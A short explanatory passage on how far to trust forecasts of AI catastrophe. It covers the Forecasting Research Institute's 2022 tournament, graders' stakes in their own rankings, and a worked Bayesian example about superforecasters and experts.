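Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently hold any particular view of those risks.

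Some of the graders also have an interest in the result. Todd chose which forecasts to compare and scored his own along with them. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the categories for grading a scenario they had written. All three report their misses and were often hard on themselves, but someone else could have picked different measures and reached a different ranking. Sarma and colleagues want people with no stake in a model to compare its predictions with what happens. They also say the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration.

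More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does affirm it, a reader who had trusted both groups equally should favour the experts by 90% to 10%. If he doesn't, she should favour the superforecasters by only 52% to 48%, because both groups thought that result far more likely.
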